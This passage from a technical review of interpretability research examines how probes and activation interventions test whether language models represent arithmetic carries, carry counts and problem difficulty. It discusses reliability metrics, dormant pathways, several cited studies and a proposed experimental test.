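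To check an edit, they trained separate validation probes for both properties, on sentences that they had not used to design the edits and in which the two properties were independent. Completeness measures how close the probe's reading for the subject comes to the intended value. Selectivity measures how little the reading for the other noun changes, and has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability combines the two:

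$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

The best results of four methods in BERT's last layer were:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
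| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the repeated removal method that Elazar and colleagues used. AlterRep uses the same probes but moves the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores poorly because no real sentence corresponds to it. "Boys" can replace "boy" in the sentence, but every English subject has a grammatical number, so no edit to the sentence could remove it. The validation probes were not trained on activations with the number removed, so errors in those probes may explain some of the low completeness.

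For carry count, too, an edit that raises or lowers $K$ is easier to interpret than one that removes it, because carry count varies between additions but is never absent. The output of a validation probe for $K$ would also change if the edit had altered only the carry bits, so the carry bits have to be among the properties that the edit should leave unchanged.

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits did better in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. These results come from one fairly old model and one simple task. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and reports that a new method is often more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM.

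### Dormant and backup pathways

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is

$$0 \times \text{unit}_1 + 2 \times \text{unit}_2 + 1 \times \text{unit}_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also contains $x$ but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

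Now suppose we swap along the direction made up of equal parts of the first two units, with $x = 5$ in the donor and $x = 1$ in the base. The formula for a one-direction swap adds 2 to each of these units, which changes the base's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had changed the unit that matters. The difference between the two problems came from the first unit and reached the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

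They found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people, say Mary and John, gives a bottle of milk to the other, whose name is the last word. Alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to represent the order of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. To detect such cases, they keep only the part of the direction that can affect the output of the next weights and check whether the swap still works.

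In their reply, Wu and colleagues apply this check to the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the correct one. Swapping the whole unit gives 5, but swapping only the part that the output weights act on gives 1.8, so the check would reject the correct unit. They add that the swaps in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, while the model got 91.6% of the sentences right. They see this as a failure to find any structure. They consider a direction that works only by combining such units to be a fact about the network, not an illusion.

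Wu and colleagues are right about the arithmetic of the check, and requiring high interchange accuracy would have ruled out the GPT-2 example. But the two directions in the toy network have identical effects on the output, so we can't tell from the swap alone which unit normally carries $x$. We also need to know which parts of the network write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues examined this for another direction, in GPT-2's residual stream, and it passed their tests. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

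Interventions can also miss a quantity that the network does use. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and others, who found that some normally inactive parts of a language model take over when researchers disable an earlier part. The network may also keep a second copy of the quantity elsewhere. If we changed $K$ at one token and the model's confidence stayed the same, either could be the reason.

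### How flexible should the search be?

Alignment search usually looks for linear subspaces, but the definition of an alignment doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the maps between activations and variables are arbitrarily flexible. Roughly speaking, the map can perform the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network, just as a flexible probe can learn to compute carries itself, so a successful alignment with such a map is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

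Requiring the map to be linear avoids this result but assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly represented variable that affected a pretrained large language model's behaviour. It also cites small recurrent networks whose representations of sequences are clearly nonlinear. The assumption seems reasonable for language models, though researchers who mostly use linear methods are unlikely to find exceptions. Even linear searches may find several alignments that work equally well, which raises the question of whether a network has one true set of features.

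### Which part of the direction has the effect?

Even if an intervention along a probe's direction changes the output, interpreting the direction by the features most similar to it may be misleading, because those features may have little to do with the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to deceive. They started from a known direction that separates true from false statements.

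To break the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This one had 16,384 features. The researchers removed different sets from layer 20 and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False":

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
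| 16 features that ranked high both in similarity to the probe and in gradient effect on the answer | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most similar to the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most similar to the probe therefore had about a third of the effect of the whole direction, well above random features. The size of the edit doesn't explain the weaker effect, since removing these features changed the activations more than removing the 12.1% set did. Features that scored well on gradient effect alone did no better, at 5.4%.

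Altering the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's readings changed 17.6% of answers. A feature's contribution depends on how strongly it is active as well as how similar it is to the probe. The probe was therefore a good guide to the relevant features only when its weights were combined with the features' activity. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one model, one layer and one task. The autoencoder also reproduces the activations only approximately, so part of the effect may come from what it leaves out.

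For carry count, this means that finding a "carry" feature close to the probe's direction would not explain why steering along that direction changes the model's behaviour. We would have to intervene on the feature itself to test whether it is responsible.

### A test for carry count

To test whether a language model uses $K$ and not just the carry bits, we want to change its representation of $K$ without changing its representation of the carries. The obvious way is to take the probe's direction for $K$, remove the part that lies along the carry-bit directions, and shift the activations along what remains.

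With ordinary regression probes, however, there is no remainder, because a probe for $K$ is exactly the sum of the probes for the carry bits. If we fit the probes on different data or use classifiers, there will be a remainder, but it may be only estimation error.

We can avoid this by choosing a target that depends on $K$ but isn't a weighted sum of the carry bits. For four-column additions, let $T$ be 1 if there are at least two carries and 0 otherwise. If all digits are equally likely, the best weighted sum of the four carry bits explains only about 68% of the variance of $T$. If the carry bits are the only information about carrying in the activations, the regression probe for $T$ is still a combination of the bit probes and again leaves no remainder. A real remainder would show that the activations contain other information about carrying.

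The test has the following steps:

1. Choose a layer of the residual stream and a token position, such as the end of the prompt. Fit regression probes there for the four carry bits, $w_1$ to $w_4$, and for $T$, $w_T$.
2. Compute the part of $w_T$ that is perpendicular to all four bit probes: $$d = w_T - \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j w_j, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_j \text{ such that } w_j \cdot d = 0 \text{ for every } j$$
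3. Check that $d$ contains real information. On new problems, a linear regression that already has the true carry bits should predict $T$ better when we add the reading $d \cdot h$. If it doesn't, stop here.
4. Replace $h$ with $h + \beta d$ while the model runs. Choose $\beta$ so that the reading for $T$ changes about as much as it normally does between problems with one carry and problems with two. Try both signs.
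5. Record the answer, the number of tokens the model writes before answering, and its confidence. Train separate validation probes for the carry bits and check that their readings stay the same.
6. Repeat the test with random directions that are also perpendicular to the bit probes, matched both in length and in how much the activations normally vary along them.

The sum 5203 + 1462 = 6665 has no carries. If the model uses the carry count, pushing the activations toward a higher count should lengthen its reasoning or lower its confidence while the answer remains 6665. Pushing toward a lower count on a problem with many carries should have the opposite effect. If the answer becomes 6675, the push has changed the carry into the tens. This can happen even if the outputs of our bit probes stay the same, because the model may read its carries along other directions.

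As we saw with erasure, the direction a probe reads can differ from the direction in which the activations normally move, so the test is worth repeating with covariances. We start with the covariance of the activations with $T$ and subtract multiples of their covariances with the carry bits until pushing the activations along the resulting direction changes none of the bit probes' readings. We can remove other proxies, such as the digits or the longest carry chain, in the same way.

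A positive result could still come from a general signal of difficulty, which would affect reasoning length whatever made the problem hard. To distinguish this from a carry count, we can replace a problem's value along $d$ with the value from a donor problem, instead of adding a fixed amount. One group of donors should have several carries. Another should have none but still be hard, like 1256 + 2142, where the tens digits sum to 9. If the model uses a carry count, only values from the first group should lengthen its reasoning, and it shouldn't matter which columns the carries are in.

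Before we interpret a null result, we should check that the test can detect a count. We could train a small transformer to write the number of carries after each sum and run the same test on it. That network has to compute $K$ for its output, so pushing its activations along $d$ should change the number it writes. If it doesn't, a null result in a language model wouldn't be evidence that the model doesn't use $K$.

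If the test works on the small network but has no effect on the language model, we can conclude that changing the signal along $d$ by a normal amount, at that layer and token, doesn't noticeably affect reasoning length or confidence. The model could still use $K$ at another token, store a backup copy of it, represent it nonlinearly, or use it for something else, such as determining whether to check the answer.

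The test also can't detect a count whose signal grows in proportion to $K$. Each carry then shifts the activations by the same extra amount, which the probes will include in that carry's own direction, so step 3 finds nothing. We could instead swap the whole activation vector at a token after the answer, where the model states its confidence. If the model uses a count, donors with the same $K$ but carries in other columns, as with 38 + 26 and 83 + 62, should leave the confidence unchanged on average, while donors with a different $K$ should change it. That result would mean that all carries affect the model's confidence alike, as they would if the model counted them, although it might count them only after the point where we swap the activations.

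## What addition models are found to represent

Researchers have looked for carries in small transformers that only do arithmetic and in general language models. They have mostly looked for the carries of individual columns, so their results bear only indirectly on the carry count $K$. But these studies show which quantities a probe for $K$ could be reading in a real network, and whether those quantities affect the model's answer.

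### Small transformers trained to add

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found the steps of column addition in separate parts of a two-layer network. The first layer mostly adds the two digits in each position. In the second layer, attention determines which positions need a carried one, and the final MLP adds it. Kruthoff identified the individual neurons that do this. Three-layer models and small models that read from left to right had the same arrangement, but for three language models with 7 billion parameters, Kruthoff claims only "suggestive evidence". Throughout, the paper looks for a carry bit at each position.

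Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them got fewer than ten of a million test questions wrong. These models write the highest digit first, so they must compute any carry from the far right before they write anything. An earlier one-layer model could only detect whether a column carries from that column's digits alone, and it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

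The accurate models sort columns into the three classes that Moj describes: no carry (0), carry (1), and uncertain ($U$), where the digits sum to 9. The units column has no incoming carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. An uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the classes are $U$, $U$ and 1 from left to right, so all three columns carry and the answer is 1003. The resolved value is the ordinary carry bit, and the length of the carry chain never appears as a separate quantity.

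Quirke and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions in four of the models. When the donor's activations changed only the carry that decides a particular digit, only that digit changed. Swaps that left the carry in the same class did not change the digit. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the output switched abruptly from one digit to the next. These models treat the carry as binary, at least at the last step.

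The models often store a carry redundantly. In one model trained on addition and subtraction, swapping a group of attention heads changed a subtraction digit every time, but swapping any single head did almost nothing. Editing one head at a time would therefore have wrongly suggested that none of them mattered.

Quirke and colleagues did not show that any single head selects the digit that decides a carry, and for the longest numbers they could not reliably locate the source of the carry signal. They also don't claim that large language models add this way.

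Carries may affect the order in which a network learns to add. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units first. In such a sum, the thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit with a random digit in the training data, the networks failed to learn any of the lower digits.

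Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information. One addend's digit usually gives no information about the answer digit in the same column unless we also know whether that column carries. If the addend's digit is 7 and the column doesn't carry, the answer digit must be at least 7. A network that has learned the carry out of a column can therefore learn that column's answer digit more easily. The researchers acknowledge that these measurements don't directly identify a carry inside the network. The target is again the carry of one column.

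### Carry values in multiplication

In multiplication, a carry can be much larger than one. Working out 5176 × 9739 by columns produces carries of 5, 8, 8, 15, 10, 5 and 5. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) looked for these values in small transformers that multiply four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. The best model got 89% of the products right when the digits had spaces between them, while a model trained without spaces got 1%.

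The model has to predict each answer digit at the space just before it. At each of these spaces, the activation vectors for different problems form a ring. Colouring the points for the thousands column by incoming carry shows that the carry values follow one another around the ring.

To test whether the model uses the carry, they paired problems that had different carries into a column but nearly always the same column sum. They then copied the vector at the space from one problem to the other after the fifth of six layers, so the last layer could still read the rest of the problem. For the thousands column and carries of 5 and 10, 84% of the answer digits changed to the value implied by the source problem's carry. The same swap worked only 15% of the time for the next column to the left. The model seems to assemble that carry at a neighbouring space first and move it later.

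Satariyan and colleagues point out that the vector could contain either the carry or the column's total including the carry, because the paired problems have the same column sum. They suggest using pairs whose column sums end in different digits to distinguish the two.

The researchers define the carry count $K$ as the number of columns that receive a nonzero carry, so $K$ is 7 in the example above, although the carries add up to 56. They chose the training problems so that every count from 0 to 7 was common. They also plotted the activations separately for each count. The points form short arcs when $K = 0$ and nearly closed rings when $K = 7$, so the results look as if they might reflect $K$ itself.

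But a ring is a property of a group of problems, and each problem contributes only one point per column. If $K = 0$, every carry is zero, so all the points lie in the same small part of the ring. If $K = 7$, every column receives a carry, and its value varies widely from problem to problem. Satariyan and colleagues attribute the effect of $K$ to how many carry values a group covers, not to a different encoding.

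We would look for $K$ in these activations by comparing problems with the same carry into the thousands column but different carry counts. If their activations differ systematically, the vector contains more than that one carry. We would still have to match the problems on the carries into the neighbouring columns, because the model also represents some of those at the wrong space.

### Carry bits in language models

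In language models, carries are often easy to decode but harder to change. Yan trained probes on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct that each predicted a single carry bit almost perfectly, but did not intervene on the activations. The carry probes were most accurate around layer 19, while probes for individual answer digits became highly accurate only around layer 28. Yan therefore places the carries at an earlier stage of computation than the digits.

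Another of Yan's experiments casts doubt on this order. Probes trained to identify the sum within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, were also close to 100% accurate by layer 19. Sums in such a range have the same first two digits, so the probe only had to find the units digit. At least in this setting, a digit of the answer was readable as early as the carries. The probes for separate digits may have seemed to lag behind because they had fewer training problems (1,000 compared with 4,000 for each range, before the test set was held out).

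Dalton found a much weaker signal in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The problems were balanced by $K$, but each probe predicted a single carry into or out of a column. At the last token of the prompt, the probes averaged about 73% accuracy across layers in the final version of the model, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, they were barely better than guessing.

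The two studies are hard to compare. Yan's model had to answer immediately, whereas Dalton's was about to reason step by step and may not have needed the carries yet. Dalton also had only 125 usable training problems for the final model, 17 of which had six digits.

Dalton's interventions mostly failed. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering by the same amount in random directions. Swapping a subspace found by alignment search gave the predicted answer 12.5% of the time, and copying the full activations of eight tokens never did. All these tests were meant to change a single digit. The kind of redundancy Quirke and colleagues found might explain some of the failures, although copying full activations should get around redundancy among heads at the same token.

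The model may also have read the carry from its own earlier text. Dalton blocked attention to the step in which the model had applied a carry, which changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random step did. Also blocking the previous step, where the model had usually computed the carry, was more disruptive than blocking a random pair of steps, but other digits changed too, so the effect was not specific to the carry. If the model can retrieve a carry from its written reasoning, changing its activations at a few tokens may not be enough to remove its access to that carry.

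### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that language models use the same three classes of columns but never resolve the uncertain ones. To write a digit, the model checks only the next column to the right and has to guess if that column sums to 9. The target is again a single carry bit, and most of the evidence comes from the model's errors.

With more addends, the next carry is harder to determine from a column's sum alone. Four addends can produce a carry of up to 3, so 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave the next carry undetermined. The accuracy of the first answer digit fell with the number of addends roughly as the rule predicts, but at about eight addends the models did worse than predicted. Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, made similar errors on six-digit numbers when a carry had to pass through a column between its two answer tokens.

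The account describes well where the errors occur, but the models can't be guessing blindly. The researchers tested them on 200 problems whose tens digits sum to 9. In 100 of them, such as 246 + 155, a carry from the ones column passes through the tens column. In the other 100, such as 256 + 142, nothing carries. A model that checked only the hundreds and tens digits couldn't distinguish the two sets. If it guessed "carry" 70% of the time, it would get the hundreds digit right in about 70% of the first set and 30% of the second. The two figures would add up to about 100% however often it guessed "carry".

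Mistral-7B got 77% of the complete answers right in the first set and 71% in the second. Gemma-2-9B got 94% and 80%. The researchers suggest that Gemma tends to write the carry when uncertain, but this can't explain why it also did well when there was no carry. Both models must have had some information about the units column.

*The Lookahead Limitation* also includes an intervention on Gemma-2-9B, using neurons that earlier work had associated with the tens digit of the answer. The researchers ran the model on problems like 347 + 231, which has no carry into the hundreds, and replaced these neurons' values with those from problems like 347 + 482, which has one. The probability of the original hundreds digit, here 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, while the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. Since the second problem's answer has 8 in the hundreds place, the model combined the first problem's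 hundreds digits with information about the second's tens digits, rather than simply copying the second's hundreds digit.

The neurons may represent a carry bit, but the tens digits also sum to 7 in one problem and 12 in the other. The neurons may instead represent this sum, and a later layer may compute the carry from it. A donor problem with a different tens sum but the same carry would help distinguish the two possibilities.

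### A continuous carry

*The Shape of Addition* replaces the carry bit with a number that varies continuously, the carry potential. For a given column, let $r_1$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

and the true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The researchers suggest that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds the result down. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is

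$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Errors should be common when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. The errors did cluster around whole numbers, and the formula fitted the error rates with an $R^2$ of 0.80 at $\sigma \approx 0.05$. This is useful evidence because off-by-one errors alone don't imply a wrong carry. Satariyan and colleagues note that if a network arranges digits in a circle, a small error in the angle also gives the neighbouring digit, but that kind of error wouldn't be expected to depend on $\Phi$.

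Probes on the last layer decoded the incoming carry with 96.8% accuracy. Rounding down the output of a regression probe for $\Phi$ gave the right carry 92.1% of the time. Rounding turns small errors near a whole number into wrong carries, so the lower score isn't evidence that the model represents the carry as discrete rather than continuous.

The researchers also steered the last layer along the direction from the average activation for "answer 4, carry 1" to the average for "answer 5, carry 2". This moved the output from 4 towards 5, and activations near the boundary needed a smaller push. But these averages differ in the answer digit as well as in the carry, and the last layer groups activations mainly by answer digit. The push would therefore move the output towards 5 even if the direction had nothing to do with carrying. For a similar reason, Satariyan and colleagues treat swaps in the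 last layer only as a check that the method works.

Both *The Shape of Addition* and the lookahead account predict trouble when the next column sums to 9, but otherwise their predictions differ. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit addition, they give these chances of a wrong carry:

| Addition | Tens digits sum to | $\Phi$ | One-digit lookahead | Noisy potential, $\sigma = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
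| 140 + 250 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 145 + 254 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 150 + 250 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 160 + 250 | 11 | 1.10 | 0% | 2% |

The errors in *AI-rithmetic* favour the noisy potential because they fell on columns summing to 10 as well as 9. The noisy potential would also explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than guessing. If the other digits are random, it predicts 68% correct hundreds digits when a carry passes through the tens and 76% when there is none. These percentages are rough, because $\sigma$ comes from a different model and a harder task.

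### Accounts without carries

Some researchers describe arithmetic in language models without treating carries as the basic units. According to Satariyan and colleagues, Nikankin and others found that pretrained models rely on a "bag of heuristics", MLP neurons that respond to particular ranges of input. They found no part of the network dedicated to routing carries. Yan likewise describes the heuristics as strategies that a small number of neurons apply to specific patterns.

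For example, one neuron might respond when one addend is above 40 and the other is above 60, and a second might respond when one is around 45 and the other is around 85. Both would respond to 47 + 85. Each makes some answers more likely, and many such neurons together could narrow the sum down to 132. The first neuron is active only when the sum exceeds 100, so its activity also indicates a carry out of the tens column, but it doesn't respond to every problem that has one.

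According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers as generalized helices and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. A helix combines a straight line, which can represent a number's size, with a circle, which can represent its last digit or digits. Adding on the circle works like turning a dial. On a dial with ten positions, 7 + 5 ends at 2, and on a dial with 100 positions, 47 + 85 ends at 32. The second dial gives the last two digits together, so there is no need to carry from the units to the tens.

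The helix account describes how numbers are arranged in the activations, while the heuristics account describes what individual neurons respond to. Both could be true, because many neurons, each responding to its own range of angles, could together produce a rotation. A carry probe could succeed under either account, because the digits of the addends and the answer determine every carry.

They are harder to reconcile with a separate carry bit that researchers can swap. If a model uses only dials and ranges, no small part of its activations should change the carry while leaving the column sums alone. The swaps in Gemma's tens neurons don't settle whether such a part exists, because the column sums changed too.

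The accounts may apply to different networks. Quirke and colleagues trained their models on addition and subtraction, with many extra examples of long carry chains. A language model learns from ordinary text, where long chains are rare and an approximate method often gives the right answer. Quirke and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found it combines lookup tables with estimates of magnitude. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that pretrained models lack an explicit carry because their training never gave it a dedicated place.

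### What a probe for the carry count would find

Under all of these accounts, a linear probe for $K$ would have some success. The table shows the best $R^2$ the probe could reach on two-column additions if the activations contained only the quantities listed. As in earlier calculations, all digits are equally likely.

| Contents of the activations | $R^2$ for $K$ |
|---|---|
| Both carry bits | 1 |
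| The three-way class of each column | 0.96 |
| Sizes of the addends, plus dials of 10 and 100 positions for the addends and the answer | 0.77 |
| Heuristics that each depend on one addend | At most 0.67 |
| Carry potential into the hundreds | 0.37 |

The 0.96 score for the three-way classes is for a probe with a separate weight for each class in each column. For ten-column additions, the score would still be 0.92. A probe could therefore predict $K$ very well from a model that only checked one digit ahead and so got many long chains wrong. The probe would do much worse on matched problems. For three columns, a probe with the best weights predicts 3.1 carries for 555 + 555 and 2.0 for 999 + 001, although both have three, because it counts each of the two uncertain columns in 999 + 001 as only about half a carry.

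The position of the probe also matters, because in Quirke and colleagues' models the resolved carries become readable only near the positions where the model writes the answer. A probe at the end of the problem might find little more than the column classes. If it predicted the carry count correctly for 555 + 555 but not for 999 + 001, this could simply be because the model had not yet resolved the chain of carries.

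The carry potential is a poor proxy for $K$ because it depends mostly on the nearest column. In a ten-column addition, the potential into the first answer digit predicts $K$ with an $R^2$ of 0.07. If a probe did much better at that position, the model would have to represent more about the addition than that potential.

For the helix, the 0.77 comes from a regression, which reads dials poorly, and a classifier or a nonlinear probe might do better. The score exceeds 0.67 because the answer's dials combine information from both addends. A probe on heuristics that respond to pairs of numbers could also exceed 0.67, and with enough of these heuristics it could predict $K$ almost perfectly. It might fail on ranges of numbers missing from its training problems, because it would have learned separate weights for different ranges. Training it on sums below 100 and testing it on larger ones would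 be a demanding test, though both sets would need to include several values of $K$.

### How strong is the case?

There is strong evidence that small networks trained on arithmetic represent individual carries. Intervening on these networks changed the digits that researchers had predicted, and the controls suggest that general disruption is unlikely to explain the changes. For language models, the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that they contain information about carries and that the neighbouring column affects the digit they write. It is unclear whether they store that information as carry bits, column sums or a continuous potential, and the answer may differ between models.

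None of these experiments targets the total number of carries, $K$. Dalton and Satariyan and colleagues use $K$ to choose or group problems, but they probe and edit individual carries, which makes sense because the correct answer depends on where the carries fall. So we can't cite their probes or interventions as evidence that a model represents or uses $K$.

Dalton's dataset already contains some of what a direct test would need. It records the total number of carries and the longest run of carries for every problem, so a researcher could fit probes for both measures to the same activations and compare the probes on problems where the two measures differ.

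Quirke and colleagues have also released their models, which would make a useful baseline. These networks output only the sum, without written reasoning whose length could depend on $K$, so they have no obvious use for $K$. If a probe for $K$ scores as well on them as on a language model, the probe's success doesn't require the language model to represent a carry count.

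## Difficulty probes in language models

Researchers can't calculate the difficulty of a contest question or programming task as they can a carry count, so they usually estimate it from how well people or models perform. A probe that predicts one such estimate may predict others poorly.

### Five targets

Studies of difficulty probes use at least five different targets:

| Target | How researchers get it | What it depends on besides the problem |
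|---|---|---|
| Human success rate | Contest or test results | Who took part |
| Success rate of many models | Running each model on the problem | Which models they run, and how |
| Structural count | Counting carries, or clauses in a logic puzzle | The notation, such as base 10 |
| Reasoning length | Counting the tokens a model writes before its answer | The model and its token limit |
| The model's own chance of success | Running one model on the problem many times | The model and its settings |

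Difficulty measures can differ a lot for the same problem. A long routine calculation may take thousands of tokens even if the model always gets it right, and a trick question may get a short wrong answer. As Olmo's results showed, a high carry count doesn't always mean a low success rate.

Success rates have the further problem that a question only strong contestants attempt can look easier than it is. Item response theory deals with this by estimating an ability $\theta_j$ for every solver and a difficulty $b_i$ for every problem together, choosing the values that best explain who solved what. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, solver $j$ gets problem $i$ right with probability

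$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

so a problem's difficulty is the ability at which a solver has an even chance.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) fitted this model to the results of 32 language models on 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical clauses can all be true at once). In programming, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an estimated ability of −0.99, and the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had −3.28. On a problem that the reasoning model solves half the time, the formula gives the chat model a 9% chance.

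The resulting scores agreed only moderately with other measures of difficulty. Their rank correlation was 0.42 with the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset, 0.56 with the number of clauses in the logic puzzles, and 0.55 with ratings from the programming site Codeforces, which come from human contestants. So even a perfect probe for one of these measures would predict another only moderately well.

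The Rasch model also gives each problem a single difficulty for all solvers, so it can't represent a problem that is hard for one model and easy for another of equal ability. The success rates include failures that have little to do with difficulty. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated ability was 1.02, below the 1.59 of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The token limit or the format of its answers is a more plausible explanation than weaker mathematical ability.

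### Reading difficulty before the answer

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to 60 model variants with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 500 mathematics problems from the AMC contests for American school students, with difficulty scores based on human results, and 500 primary-school word problems from GSM8K, with scores based on language models' results. They also used programming problems with human ratings from Codeforces.

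Lugoloobi and Russell saved the activations at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a separate probe for each layer and token. They trained each probe on 80% of the problems and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The best rank correlations were 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. They conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty derived from other models.

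The comparison can't establish this, because the two mathematics sets differ in their problems as well as in their kind of label. GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, and a narrow range of difficulty lowers a correlation even if the probe is just as precise. For example, if a probe has a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty, testing it on problems whose difficulty varies only 40% as much, with errors of the same size, would lower the correlation to about 0.60. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that noise in the model-based scores may also contribute.

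The AMC scores are surprisingly similar across models. The lowest was 0.82, for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. According to the fitted power law, making a model a hundred times larger reduces the gap to a perfect correlation by only about a fifth. A model with 0.5 billion parameters can presumably solve few contest problems, so the probe doesn't seem to need a model that can solve them. It might predict difficulty from the wording or topic alone.

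A model could also have memorized where in a contest a problem appeared, because AMC problems have been online for years with their contest and question numbers. Later questions tend to be harder, so position would help predict difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell report no text-only or untrained-network baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 0.88 comes from such sources.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a later study with Lugoloobi as corresponding author, addresses some of this. Its probes predict the model's own success rate over repeated attempts, again from activations before the first token of the answer. On mathematics and programming tasks, they substantially outperformed predictions from question length and from TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. Word counts therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but a text classifier that used word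 order might do better, as with Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes for cognitive demand.

The study also compared human and model difficulty on the same AMC problems, so differences between problem sets can't explain differences between the two labels. Model difficulty differed from human difficulty, and differed more when the models reasoned at length. A probe for human difficulty is therefore poorly suited to predicting when a model will fail, especially during long reasoning, where people most want to use it.

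Some uses of a probe require only accurate predictions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes to send each question to one of several models, which could beat the best single model while cutting the cost by up to 70% on MATH. This would work equally well if the probes relied on a proxy, as long as the proxy stayed reliable on the questions users ask.

A success rate also depends on how we run the model. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, may change the success rate. It doesn't change the activations at the end of the prompt, because the model computes them before the temperature is applied. The same activation vector can therefore have a different correct label at each temperature. The probe has to learn from its training labels which temperature applies, so at least that part of its prediction can't come from something the model has represented.

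### How much of it is topic?

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) directly tested several possible proxies in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. They fitted a linear regression to the last token of each problem in DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty labels that they describe as human annotations. They then computed partial correlations, controlling for prompt length, topic, and the entropy of the model's first token, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible first tokens.

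The first and last columns of numbers below are their rank correlations between the probe's prediction and the difficulty label. We calculated the middle column from other correlations they report.

| Model | No controls | Controlling for entropy only | Controlling for entropy, length and topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
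| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the correlation stays positive in all three models. But most of it disappears, and entropy explains very little of the loss. Prompt length can't explain much either, since its correlation with difficulty was 0.00 for Qwen and at most 0.25 for the others. The remaining candidate is topic. If advanced subjects mostly have high difficulty labels in DeepMath, a probe can score well just by recognizing the subject.

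Whether this makes topic a proxy depends on what we want from the probe. A person estimating difficulty would also use the topic, and a model could do the same and then rely on the estimate. But the low partial correlations mean the probe is much worse at ranking two problems from the same topic by difficulty, especially in Qwen.

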